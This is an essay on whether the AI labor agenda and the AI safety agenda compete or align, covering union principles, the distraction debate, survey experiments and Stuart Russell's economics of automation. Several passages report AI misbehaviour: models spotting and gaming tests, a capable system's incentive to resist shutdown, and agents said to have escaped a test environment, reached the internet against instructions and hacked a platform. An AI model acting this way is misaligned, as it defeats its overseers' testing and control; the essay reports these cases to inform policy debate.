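# Whether the AI labor agenda and the AI safety agenda compete or align

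## What each agenda asks for, and three ways they could conflict

The AI labor agenda, promoted by unions, artists' associations and their allies, is a set of demands to protect jobs, pay, working conditions, creators' rights and workers' say over the use of artificial intelligence. The AI safety agenda is a set of demands, backed by a body of research, for preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI, above all the loss of human control. It began among computer scientists and philosophers, and its supporters now include employees of the leading AI companies as well as campaigners who want to stop those companies. Some people on each side see the other agenda as a rival for public attention and political effort. Others think both agendas express the same basic complaint, that a few companies are making decisions for everybody else.

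### The labor agenda

In the United States the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions that represents nearly 15 million workers, has put its version of the labor agenda into one document. The federation launched its Workers First Initiative on AI in October 2025, and the initiative's eight principles fill the four pages of the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In outline:

1. Employers should bargain with unions over the adoption of AI. Workers who lose their jobs to it should get advance notice, income support and retraining, and the law should keep employers from using surveillance to find and punish union organizers.
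2. Workers should know what data their employer collects about them, and the employer should need their consent. A human should review automated decisions, and workers should be able to appeal those that affect schedules, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. Employers should test AI systems before and during use, and people who report harms need whistleblower protection.
3. Developers should obtain creators' explicit consent, and pay them, before training AI on their work. Performers and athletes need protection against the copying of their voices and likenesses.
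4. Unions and employers should run AI training together, through registered apprenticeships among other programs.
5. Workers and unions should take part from the beginning in AI research that taxpayers fund.
6. Employers should explain AI decisions in terms that workers can understand. Workers should be free to override an AI system on their professional judgment, especially where lives are at stake, and companies whose systems cause harm should face significant financial penalties.
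7. Government agencies should set an example as buyers. They should spend no public money on unsafe systems, and should negotiate early with public employees' unions over any AI tool that affects their work.
8. The law should bar algorithmic decisions that exclude people by race, gender, age or disability, and there should be serious consequences for using AI to undermine elections.

Unions have long bargained over machinery, but automated management is newer. Monitoring software records what workers do, such as their movements around a warehouse or pauses between tasks, and other software uses the record to assign shifts, issue warnings or fire people. A manager may never review the case. Some employers count "time off task", the minutes in which the system registers no work, and penalize workers who have too many of them.

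Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, gave an example in a speech at the National Press Club in Washington on April 28, 2026. In the version reported by Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026), a worker reported feeling ill, an AI system told the worker to keep working or risk dismissal, and the worker died. The National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* instead describes an Amazon worker with back pain who died on the job after an algorithm denied them a new assignment. These may be two tellings of one case. Neither account includes a reply from the employer or evidence that the software's decision caused a death, so the story is better evidence of what unions fear than of how often it happens. Shuler objected that there was no human being involved who could have applied common sense.

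In the same speech, Shuler presented the federation's survey of more than 1,200 workers. Broadband Breakfast reported that 95 percent wanted a human to make decisions on hiring, firing and pay, and 94 percent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. Only 7 percent said their employer had disclosed such monitoring. But only about half said their employer used AI at all, so the 7 percent figure does not measure concealment.

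Shuler calls the labor movement "anti-greed" and denies that it is against technology. What unions have won so far fits that description. Hsu (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, describes hospital software that calculates how many hours of nursing care each patient needs, which affects how many nurses the hospital puts on a shift. Nurses objected that the software missed things an experienced nurse would see. Their union, National Nurses United, got some hospitals to negotiate over such systems but has not been able to stop hospitals from using them.

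### The safety agenda

The central fear of the safety agenda is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led this scientific review with guidance from more than 100 experts. Developers train a model on data rather than writing its behavior line by line, and they still understand its inner workings poorly, so training may leave it with aims they did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. People can usually correct a weak misaligned system, but they might fail to correct one that can plan, work for long stretches without supervision and recognize when somebody is checking on it. In the worst case, AI causes human extinction or humanity permanently loses control over its future, which researchers call an existential risk.

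The most widely accepted safety demand is testing before release. Developers and outside evaluators set a model tasks to find out, for instance, whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies then promise to add certain safeguards if the results show that a model has reached a certain capability. Bengio's team counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025, most of them under no legal obligation. The team also found that reliable testing had become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test.

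Campaigners ask for more than tests. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, demands that human operators be able to shut down any powerful AI system promptly. It would also rule out systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Ensuring that an off-switch works is difficult because a system cannot reach its goal once somebody has switched it off, so a capable enough system has a reason to prevent shutdown, whatever its goal is.

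The most drastic demand is to halt the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls on governments to prohibit this development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can proceed safely and controllably.

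It is still hard to judge how near the danger is. Bengio's team, using evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) evaluates the evidence itself. The researchers used existing accounts of how control could fail to identify the properties an AI system would need, then collected tests of those properties and judged whether the tests measure what their designers intended. They found that current and near-term models may have some of the properties, but that the evidence is too thin and inconsistent to establish this. They said explicitly that this weak result reflects an immature science of testing and does not show that the risk is low.

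METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, reached a somewhat firmer view of one company after examining non-public data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers AI that speeds up AI research, which matters for control because faster progress leaves people less time to test each new system. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15, 2026 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

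### Divisions within each camp

Neither agenda belongs to a single group, and some labor unions disagree about how much AI there should be. Electricians are earning good money from the AI boom. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which has about 900,000 members, opposes a moratorium on building data centers, while National Nurses United has endorsed one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Both unions can still sign a list of principles about bargaining and transparency.

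Workers' concerns about AI differ by occupation. In its July 2026 resolution *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) opposed AI tools for elementary school pupils. It also pledged to fight for workers' right to refuse unsafe or untested systems that an employer brings in without consulting them, and called for a "tech tax" on AI-driven profits, large-scale automation and data centers. For drivers, a ride-hailing company's software can already cut off their accounts, and driverless cars may later replace them altogether.

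How well creative workers are protected depends a good deal on whether they have an employer. An actor on a union production can rely on a contract that limits digital copies of their face and voice. A freelance illustrator usually has nobody to bargain with, and American labor law gives independent contractors no protected right to bargain collectively. The AFL-CIO's third principle, on copyright, therefore matters far more to that illustrator than the first.

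People on the safety side disagree about whether advanced AI development should continue at all. Safety researchers at an AI company test and monitor models that the company intends to use or sell, and Anthropic publishes reports on the catastrophic risks of its own systems. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit what, as it points out, many leading companies have set as their goal for the coming decade. A good test result can give a company researcher a reason to release a model, while a campaigner may see that release as continuing a race that ought to stop.

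### Three questions

Asking whether the agendas compete can mean asking whether attention to one reduces attention to the other, whether a measure that serves one helps or harms the other, or who decides what counts as safety. People who argue about the subject often switch between these questions, though the answers may differ.

The distraction argument is that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. A person can become more afraid of human extinction without becoming less afraid of losing a job, and an experiment on readers can test whether one fear displaces the other. A legislature's time and a foundation's budget are more nearly fixed, so an hour or a dollar spent on one cause is more likely to be taken from another. Evidence about readers' worries is therefore weak evidence about whether the two agendas compete for funding or legislative time.

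The two agendas have to be compared measure by measure. Several of the AFL-CIO's demands could appear word for word in a safety campaigner's program: testing before use, protection for whistleblowers, a human's right to override the machine, and liability for harm. But the same words can cover different work. Testing whether scheduling software leads to injuries among warehouse staff does not reveal whether a model would resist shutdown. Other measures have opposite effects on different workers. A halt to more powerful AI might save an office worker's job but lose an electrician a contract, since developers expect to need more computing power and more data centers to supply it. The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026) demanded that union labor build and operate the data centers, so the federation also has a stake in their construction.

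Copyright is another such case. The 2024 Statement on AI Training, which thousands of writers, musicians and actors signed, condemns the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI as a threat to their makers' livelihoods. A law to that effect would serve creators, and it might also slow AI developers down, although the statement does not mention catastrophe. The connection is closer in the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who devoted one of his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC to the future of work in a world with general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do, or quickly learn, any intellectual task a human can do. (The *International AI Safety Report* has the same term in a weaker sense, for existing models that can handle a wide variety of tasks.)

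People disagree about what "safety" covers. When the AFL-CIO announced its principles, it claimed a national consensus for "worker-centered AI safety", and Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, called unregulated AI an "existential threat" to workers, the public and humanity. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three catastrophic threats (misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons), but not mass job loss. A model could do well on all three and still be used to run a warehouse the way Shuler described. Other safety documents cover more. Bengio's team lists labor market effects among the risks of AI, and the preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence lists both "human economic obsolescence" and extinction as concerns.

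The choice of word reflects a question about who should have power over AI. In "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 essay in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argue for a sociotechnical approach to safety, which means studying an AI system together with the people, firms and institutions that build and use it. AI companies hold much of the information and have some control over what outsiders may publish about it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. For METR's November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. The Statement on Superintelligence would give scientists and the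 public the decision on whether to develop superintelligence. The AFL-CIO wants workers to decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI, with much of this decided through collective bargaining.

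## The view that the safety agenda crowds out workers' concerns

### Lazar and Nelson's essay

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a one-page article published in *Science* in July 2023, Lazar and Nelson argue that only a sociotechnical approach can limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. The spread of large language models had worried many people enough that they turned to the field of AI safety for answers. The major AI companies were purportedly investing heavily in this young field while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from current systems. The United Kingdom had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning a summit on AI safety. People were already setting research priorities, and Lazar and Nelson thought that the technical agenda then prevailing could not answer the critical questions.

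For example, an engineer can check that warehouse scheduling software produces the schedules its buyer asked for. But checking whether it is safe for the staff also requires looking at what the buyer asked for and whether a worker who objects to a shift can get it changed.

The point about company teams is the argument's closest thing to evidence of a trade-off, since the same firms were spending more on one kind of safety and less on another. It doesn't establish that the cuts funded the increase, because companies cut staff for many reasons. The argument is also about research priorities, and other writers applied it to workers.

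Lazar and Nelson dispute who sets the terms of safety, and someone who fears human extinction could accept their whole argument. They propose bringing other kinds of expertise into the field. Technical researchers would lose some control over its priorities, but no one would have to stop trying to prevent a catastrophe. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* is blunter about control, describing the dispute over AI as "a fight about power, not progress". It objects to prophecies of doom and utopia because both treat the public as passive witnesses.

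### Chen on "safety" as a banner

Brian Chen, policy director of the research organization Data & Society, did apply the complaint to workers. The organization's reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, begins with Lazar and Nelson's essay.

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, was responding to a speech Vice President Kamala Harris gave on November 1, 2023. Harris said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities, which seemed to settle the dispute between the two agendas. President Biden's new executive order on AI likewise combined measures on housing, work and education with technical protocols for the most advanced models. Chen thought this was smart politics but a risk for anyone who wanted deeper change. Chen argued that once every harm counts as a safety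 problem, officials will turn to standards, audits and reporting requirements, which don't address what Chen says makes AI profitable, "endless surveillance and the decline of worker power".

Chen cites American policing as a precedent. In *The First Civil Right*, the political scientist Naomi Murakawa describes how the Truman administration defined a right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence", in order to protect Black Americans from white mobs. This made lawful violence look legitimate. Reformers ended up arguing about whether the police had followed procedure, while prisons grew. Chen fears that people who set out to challenge workplace surveillance will end up checking that the software has passed its audit.

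Chen argues by analogy and gives no case of an AI audit displacing a union demand. The AFL-CIO has since done roughly what Chen advised against, combining testing and bargaining rights under the name "worker-centered AI safety". But Chen's worry is a good reason to ask whether any given safety law gives workers a new power or only requires more reports to an agency.

### Criti-hype

The computational linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna dispute that AI poses a catastrophic danger. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026), who opposes their view, describes their book *The AI Con* (2025) as an attempt to debunk talk of existential risk as a scam. According to Phillips, they consider AI an elaborate autocomplete that pieces words together without understanding them. Hanna also objects to AI on class grounds. In *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, Hayes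 (2026) quotes Hanna's view that AI is "leveraged as a cudgel against the working class".

These critics often use the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, coined in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In their view, someone who warns that a machine could destroy the world also advertises its power.

Richard Seymour makes this argument at length in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He discusses recent warnings from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next decade above 10 percent. Seymour accepts that both believe what they say. But he argues that their belief is useful to a company, which can claim that conscientious people should build the technology before worse people do,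 and that such a powerful technology deserves a huge share of society's resources.

Seymour also attacks the theory behind the fear, arguing that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. On this view, researchers who attribute a goal to a model are describing a regularity in its output, and they mistake that description for a cause that could generate further goals, such as self-preservation. But this objection doesn't remove the danger. An opinion piece in Common Dreams points out that AI systems have pursued the objectives people gave them by methods their creators neither anticipated nor controlled, and calls that "dangerous enough".

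Hype can also hurt people more directly. In *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026), Branko Marcetic blames exaggerated claims about AI for its use in war and health care before it was ready, and for people's willingness to accept its mistakes. A hospital manager who believes those claims is more likely to trust the software over a nurse's judgment.

Phillips replied in the same magazine the day after Seymour's article. Phillips grants that earlier panics, such as those over Y2K and nanotechnology, came to nothing, but points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf there really is a wolf. OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test environment, reached the internet against explicit instructions and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Many of the people raising the alarm also have nothing to sell. Phillips's examples include Andrew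 Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of systemic risk to banks.

A warning about banks is good evidence that the alarm is more than marketing, though it is no evidence for human extinction. Phillips says that readers needn't find extinction especially plausible to take advanced AI seriously. The article's photo caption in Jacobin calls for labor power and state regulation to "form a pincer movement" against the dangers, which would make unions and safety regulators allies. But Phillips's evidence doesn't fully answer Seymour, who thinks that a sincere warning can still do harm. Answering that objection requires examining the warnings' actual effects.

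### The distraction argument, premise by premise

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes their verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned this editorial and similar articles into a formal argument:

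1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets tech executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they advocate self-regulation. It leads AI companies to frame that discussion around future risks. And it leads politicians to aim their legislation at AI that may exist one day.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
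3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one of its two premises. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Their reasons deserve more attention than their doubt itself, because one co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused this growth, and they suggest that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of extinction. Seymour's article contains a partial answer: fear of existential risk was part of the justification for founding OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT.

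Swoboda and colleagues reply that AI executives already had money and influence. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down the risks of their products. Many academics and other people without a financial interest also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. These are fair points about where the influence comes from, but they don't show that it is harmless. Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it is a more immediate danger than extinction.

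The evidence about how companies frame the discussion is anecdotal. Google's chief executive called historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline, so companies do respond to present embarrassments. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company profits from advertising its dangers.

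Swoboda and colleagues have better evidence on legislation. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. Politicians were still acting on present harms, although nobody knows how much more they would have done if they had never heard of existential risk.

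The second premise assumes a fixed supply of attention and resources. Swoboda and colleagues answer that regulating current harms may also reduce existential risk, and that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. They concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Overall, they conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

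That finding applies to the argument as reconstructed from press coverage. A union could argue more simply that safety work takes up officials' limited time and leaves less for workers' concerns, without making any claims about hype or executives. Testing that argument would require finding out what the officials would otherwise have done.

### What happens to readers' worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

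Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants read five items about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

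The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, some results would look significant by chance, so "significant" here means significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | +0.28 on a 5-point scale, significant | – | +0.25 on a 5-point scale, significant; +0.31 on a 10-point scale, not significant |
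| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | +0.18 on a 5-point scale, significant | – | +0.12 on a 5-point scale and +0.14 on a 10-point scale, neither significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (10-point scale) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (10-point scale) | – | −0.42, borderline (adjusted P = 0.051) | +0.11, not significant |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people think it was more capable of immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. The fall of 0.42 points in the second study does point toward distraction, and it only just missed the usual threshold for significance, but it did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines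 they had read.

The experiments are decent evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop worrying about their jobs. But job loss was only one of the immediate harms they covered, alongside others such as bias and misinformation. They also measured reactions to five headlines, and years of news coverage may have a different effect.

Some people on the safety side have read more into the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites it as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments measured only people's worries, not budgets or officials' time.

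Safety campaigners may need to talk more about workers' concerns to win lasting public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to keep the public mobilized, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the scenario to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about nearer harms, such as disruption to employment.

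### Funding and regulators' attention

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, which shaped much of the international debate, prioritized speculative catastrophes and treated safety as a narrow technical matter. This opened what they call a "visibility gap" between the risks that governments discussed and the harms that researchers had documented, including labor exploitation and copyright violations.

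They documented the harms thoroughly, combining 64 articles found by following references from a core set with 114 from a search of five databases. After removing duplicates, they had 167 papers, from which they drew 14 categories of risk and harm. But they did not measure attention to these harms systematically, for instance by counting the hours the summit gave to each subject or tracing where the money went. Their review shows that governments had plenty to discuss, but the claim that existential risk pushed these harms off the agenda rests on their reading of events.

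Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings like the summit naturally concentrate on global dangers, much as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than habitat loss. This reply is weaker for labor, which is also a global issue because AI companies hire low-paid data workers across borders. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) consider the Zurich experiments alongside the case made by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, and still regard it as an open question whether the two agendas compete for funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

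Some of the gap may have another cause. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has left the debate to the right. Kagan-Kans does not include organized labor in the charge, but if the argument is right, unions had fewer allies in these debates than they might have had, and safety researchers did not cause that shortage.

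### Attempts to widen the field

Lazar helped organize a workshop at Stanford on November 16 and 17, 2023, for safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The most interesting argument for workers in the report *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) comes from technical safety research. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that, under mild assumptions, when a system pushes as hard as it can to improve only some of the things people care about, the results eventually become arbitrarily bad for those people, because the system improves those things by sacrificing the others.

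Safety researchers use this result to explain why a slightly wrong goal can be dangerous. Hadfield-Menell pointed out at Stanford that the same mathematics applies when the ignored things are an excluded group's interests, so the group ends up worse off rather than just missing out on the benefits. Warehouse software that counted parcels and ignored back injuries would, if pushed hard enough, increase injuries to move more parcels. Audience members questioned how well the proof fits real systems, since it assumes that the things people care about are independent of each other.

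Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued that concentrated corporate power lets AI developers extract cheap labor from the Global South, and that safety frameworks must take this exploitation into account.

The following year Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, cited Lazar and Nelson and offered 15 proposals, most of which came from a separate 2023 workshop in Berkeley. One proposal is to identify support for whistleblowers at AI companies, which overlaps with the AFL-CIO's demand for whistleblower protection. Another would require feedback from diverse stakeholders before companies deploy powerful systems. None is about employment, although the introduction mentions economists' work on automation. The omission shows that a sociotechnical agenda can leave out jobs, but it is weak evidence of indifference to them, because the group dropped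 ideas that attracted little support or involved no new research, such as creating public institutions.

Governments have also used "safety" in different ways. *Contesting AI Safety*, in Tech Policy Press, contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which safety included preventing discrimination, with SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed.

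In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a definition meant to end this kind of dispute. A research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Economic harm would count, as would training AI on artists' work without their consent. They care about the label because the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and whom governments treat as experts. Under their definition, people would judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, and researchers on social harms would join political discussions of safety alongside those working on catastrophes.

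The *International AI Safety Report* already meets part of this demand by covering labor market effects. Garrison Lovely's Jacobin article *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) even counts extreme labor market disruption as an existential risk, which stretches the term a good deal.

Even with a wider definition, people would still have to decide how to divide a budget between warehouse injuries and engineered pandemics. The wider definition also would not satisfy Chen, who objected to the broad label. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, 2025) comes closer to meeting Chen's objection because it recommends more than audits. It proposes collective licensing, so that people receive fair compensation when developers train models on their data, and a "pro-worker framework" for governing AI worldwide. If governments adopted measures like these in the name of safety, Chen's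 prediction would be wrong.

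## The view that loss of work and loss of control are one problem

Hazra's proposals would add work to what safety policy protects. Stuart Russell, who is best known for research on keeping AI under human control, has always treated work as part of the same subject. He expects the kind of AI that threatens control to replace people in most jobs as well.

Russell's main statement on work is the third of his four Reith Lectures, *AI in the economy* (2021), broadcast on BBC Radio 4 on December 15, 2021. According to *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary on a socialist website, Russell concluded that general-purpose AI would push "virtually all sectors into decreased employment" and that the new wealth would flow upward, and he knew of no near-term solution "other than redistribution". The summary is "quick and sketchy" by its own description,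 but Russell explained his reasoning about jobs at greater length soon afterwards, in an interview that Robin Pomeroy published as *The promises and perils of AI*.

### How automation can create jobs and then destroy them

In 1930, John Maynard Keynes used "technological unemployment" to mean job loss when machines save labor faster than people find new uses for it. Russell told Pomeroy that economists long believed they had a mathematical proof that this was impossible. In his lecture, Russell used the example of a paintbrush to explain why he disagrees. The algebra and figures here illustrate that example and are not Russell's own.

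Suppose that painting a house takes h hours, that painters earn w dollars an hour and that labor is the only cost. A paint job then costs wh. If people have Q(wh) houses painted each year at that price, the total number of hours that painters work is

L = h × Q(wh)

A wider brush reduces h, so each house needs less work, but more people can afford to have one painted. Whether employment rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. L changes with h at the rate Q × (1 − e). This rate is negative when e is above 1, so employment rises as h falls, whereas employment falls along with h when e is below 1.

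The table follows a town of about 5,000 houses, where painters earn $20 an hour and work 2,000 hours a year.

| Tool | Hours per house | Price | Houses painted a year | Full-time painters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fine brush | 1,000 | $20,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Ordinary brush | 100 | $2,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Spray gun | 10 | $200 | 4,000 | 20 |
| Supervised robots | 1 | $20 | 5,000 | 2.5 |

The ordinary brush cuts the price of painting a house to a tenth and sales rise a hundredfold, so there is work for ten times as many painters. The town then begins to run out of unpainted houses, so when the spray gun cuts the price to a tenth again, sales only quadruple and 30 painters lose their jobs.

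Employment in textiles, steel and cars followed this curve, rising and then falling. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, built a simple model of demand that accurately predicts this pattern. Years of job growth under automation are therefore poor evidence that a trade will keep adding jobs.

The 30 painters may still find other work. Russell accepts that automation has compensating effects, since cheaper painting leaves people with more money to spend on other things, which somebody has to produce. But this requires parts of the economy that machines have not yet taken over. To show what happens when no such parts remain, he imagines a technology that gives every person on Earth a twin who is "more cheerful and less hungover" and willing to work for nothing. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he says that nobody would keep their job.

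That answer is a little hasty, because one twin each would only double the labor force, and employers who couldn't get enough twins would still have reason to hire people. The argument works better for software, which a company can copy as long as it has the computers to run it. Even then, if machines are scarce, companies might reserve them for the tasks where their advantage over people is greatest and hire people for the rest, but those jobs might not pay a living wage. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, describe machines that drive wages down until labor becomes economically redundant.

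Russell thinks people will keep an advantage in work that depends on knowing what it is like to be human, such as childcare, care of the elderly and psychotherapy. When James Manyika objected, in the McKinsey Global Institute's *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*, that machines could mimic empathy, Russell replied that he values someone actually caring about him, not just appearing to. But most of these jobs pay badly. He compares a babysitter's $6 an hour with an orthopedic surgeon's $6,000, and blames the low pay on the lack of training and of any science of how one person can improve another's life. A union might add that care workers have had little bargaining power.

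### Young workers' jobs in 2026

In the Pomeroy interview, Russell said the median expert estimate for the arrival of general-purpose AI was around 2045, and he thought it might take longer. By December 2025, he was saying on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that political leaders were "suddenly staring 80% unemployment in the face".

Nothing like that has appeared in the employment figures, but there are signs of trouble for people starting their careers. In the Stanford paper *No Widespread Displacement...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible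 fall in total employment.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the Canadian decline. The gaps between more and less exposed jobs in France and the United States are harder to explain without AI, though other differences between those jobs could account for some of the gaps.

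None of these studies can confirm or refute Russell's forecast, which is about AI that can do nearly everything. Falling employment in most sectors at once, with no growing sector to absorb the workers, would be evidence for it. The economist Daniel Susskind (2026) points out that earlier generations repeatedly overestimated how much machines would replace workers because they underestimated how much machines would raise demand for workers. In the Gresham College recording of the lecture, he distinguishes frictional unemployment, where there is enough work but people cannot do it, from structural unemployment, where there isn't enough work. He does not expect the age of labor to end in the short or medium run.

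Even frictional unemployment harms the people who go through it. Russell doubts that someone who has driven a truck for 25 years can easily move into caring for the elderly, and he says the world does not need 2.5 billion data scientists.

The early figures could also mislead in either direction. The essay *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that an industry takes decades to adapt to AI, and that even software engineering has hardly begun. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path on which wages rise during the first stage of automation and collapse before automation is complete, so several good years for workers would not be reassuring.

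### The same goal behind both dangers

The first link between unemployment and loss of control is the goal of AI developers. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, writes that the field has aimed for general-purpose AI from its beginning. To explain the appeal, he calculates that giving everyone on Earth a standard of living that only 12 percent of Americans now exceed would raise the world's output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Discounted at 5 percent, that extra income is worth $13.5 quadrillion today. A general-purpose system could make this possible because it would have every human skill, so nobody would need to employ large numbers of specialists to design a bridge or run a factory, and much of the saving would come from eliminating their jobs.

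The same competence also threatens human control. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, developers give a machine a fixed objective, but people are bad at stating objectives completely. He imagines asking a machine to reverse ocean acidification and getting a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen. Such a machine becomes harder to switch off as it becomes more capable.

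For general-purpose AI, this common origin is a fair answer to the distraction argument, since a warning about the technology can serve both causes. But narrower systems also threaten many jobs. Russell estimated that a robot able to pick any object off a warehouse shelf would eliminate three or four million jobs at once, and that self-driving taxis, at perhaps a quarter of the usual fare, threaten about 25 million drivers. Neither machine needs to be intelligent enough to escape human control. So it seems that a ban on superintelligence would do nothing to protect the warehouse workers or the drivers, who would still need a union contract or a law about automation.

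### Why an obedient machine can still replace people

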